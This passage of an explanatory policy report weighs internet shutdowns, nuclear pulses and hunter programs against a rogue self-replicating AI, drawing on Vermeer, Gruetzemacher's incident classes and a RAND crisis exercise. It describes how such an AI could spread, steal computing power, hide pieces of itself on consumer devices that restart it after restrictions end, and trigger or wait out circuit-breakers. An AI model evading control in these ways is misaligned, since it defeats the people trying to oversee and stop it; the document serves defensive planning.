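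Physical disconnection would be more robust, but the internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain. He considers it impossible to cut every physical connection quickly enough to help.

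Cutting the undersea cables would mostly separate regions. That might protect a region the AI had not reached, but copies would keep spreading within the others, as COVID-19 did in other Chinese cities after Wuhan was locked down. The loss of bandwidth would slow the spread of large models most. Over a surviving link of 1 Mbit/s, a 13.5 GB model would take 30 hours to copy, and a 500 GB model about 46 days. Copies could still easily exchange short messages.

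Vermeer's conclusions depend partly on how capable the AI is. The replicators that researchers have built so far are much weaker than the one he imagines, and some of them downloaded their model from a public website. Losing domain names or major exchanges could seriously hinder a weaker AI like these, but such an AI is also less likely to justify shutting down the internet.

### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

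Vermeer also considers destroying the AI's hardware with high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics below. But he estimates that each pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

Buildings would also protect many computers. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, reduces the field tenfold. The pulses might damage the electricity grid more than the computers, and people need the grid as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option may not be viable, and it is hard to see a case where it would be.

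His third option is specialised AI. One type of program, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But to win, the hunter might need so much independence that people couldn't control it.

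Vermeer considers these programs more promising than a pulse or a shutdown, but highly speculative. The nearest precedent is the patching worm Welchia, which clogged networks even more than Blaster did. The programs also need the network to reach infected machines, so shutting down the internet would stop them from spreading. Vermeer suggests using the programs first and a shutdown afterwards.

### Containing an AI and then removing it

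Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes choosing a response by the severity of the incident and by whether the AI is working against its human opponents. He divides incidents into three classes:

| Class | Disruption to infrastructure | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches and sandboxes | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
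| 1 | Significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems; dividing national networks | Cutting networks; denying the AI computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people could intervene. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against an adversary, he recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

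This distinction is useful, but speed matters as well as intent. A fast replicator could spread widely while officials were still seeking authorisation, so the first steps against an adversary may also need to be automatic. Gruetzemacher allows for this only in extreme circumstances. But an adversary could deliberately trigger a circuit-breaker to cause disruption, or stay quiet until it resets. An automatic first step should therefore cause so little disruption that false alarms are tolerable, and a person should decide when to reverse it.

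Containment stops the AI from acting freely but doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the measures too early "essentially resets the clock". In one of his examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions end. Leaving the network off indefinitely or replacing the infected equipment would prevent this, but he doubts that people would choose either unless the damage had been close to existential.

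If defenders patch machines while the internet is down, the AI will have fewer machines to spread to when service resumes. But most machines receive their patches over the internet, so defenders would need another way to deliver them.

### What participants wanted in a crisis exercise

RAND ran a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, starting in the spring, with different participants each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

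Participants wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan if they blamed China for the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if they blamed a rogue AI. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A global shutdown would therefore be hard to coordinate, because governments would first have to agree on who was responsible.

In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the vehicles, robots and infrastructure under attack. They wanted to know which systems they could switch off individually, which critical infrastructure to unplug first, and what the side effects would be. They also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

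The exercise is better evidence of what plans are missing than of what officials would decide. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours, and decisions to switch things off had no real consequences.

### Would a global cut be worth it?

To apply the break-even rule, a government has to estimate the chance that the threat is real, the loss if nobody acts, the share of that loss the cut would prevent, and the harm the cut would do. For a global shutdown, all four are unknown. No comparable AI incident has occurred from which to estimate the first three, and local outages are a poor guide to the harm a global shutdown would do.

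Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler threshold: use a class of measures once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measures would cause. That threshold is too low for an unreliable measure. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real and a shutdown would avert a tenth of the loss, the potential loss has to be 20 times the damage from the shutdown to justify it. The threshold could also trigger action too late, because an AI that is still doubling may have done little damage by the time officials need to act.

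If the potential loss is human extinction, even a small chance of stopping the AI could justify a shutdown that does enormous damage, provided the shutdown improves humanity's chances overall. A shutdown that harms defenders more than the AI becomes a worse choice as the potential loss grows.

A smaller shutdown is often easier to justify. Suppose disconnecting one region or industry costs a hundredth as much as a global shutdown and averts a tenth as much of the loss. It would be worth doing at a tenth of the probability needed to justify the global shutdown, so officials could act much earlier. They could also rehearse it to measure its cost and how long it takes.

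Disconnecting the controls of power and water systems from the internet could prevent deaths even if the AI kept spreading elsewhere. A region that the AI hadn't reached could cut its connections to outside networks, much as American Samoa closed its border to keep out influenza in 1918. Neither measure would help much if the AI were already inside the systems or region being cut off, unless defenders could also remove it.

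Preparing for a cut has its own risks. Some participants in the RAND exercise worried that putting shutdown switches in many products could harm security and civil rights. An attacker could trigger a badly protected switch, and Iran's government has repeatedly used its control of the country's internet gateway against protesters.

### Would a shutdown disarm the defenders?

Defenders would lose much of their ability to respond if the internet went down. They use it to share warnings, study samples of malicious software and distribute patches. During WannaCry, hospitals that shut down their email missed official advice. Vermeer acknowledges that after a shutdown, people would have to coordinate removing the AI without the internet.

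A shutdown doesn't have to cut off everyone. When Iran shut down its internet in January 2026, it left its routes in place partly because withdrawing them would have prevented the authorities from giving access to approved people and organisations, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026). A government could use the same method to keep hospitals, security teams and software suppliers connected. Defenders could also build a separate communications system in advance. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise wanted one because they expected the AI to have compromised ordinary networks.

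This is a good reply for a country with a central gateway and a tested list of essential users. It is much weaker for a global shutdown, because no single gateway could enforce such a list. An AI could also target the approved users, since their connections would be among the few still working. Defenders would therefore need to keep the list short and limit what each connection could carry, for example allowing text messages and signed software updates but not other files.
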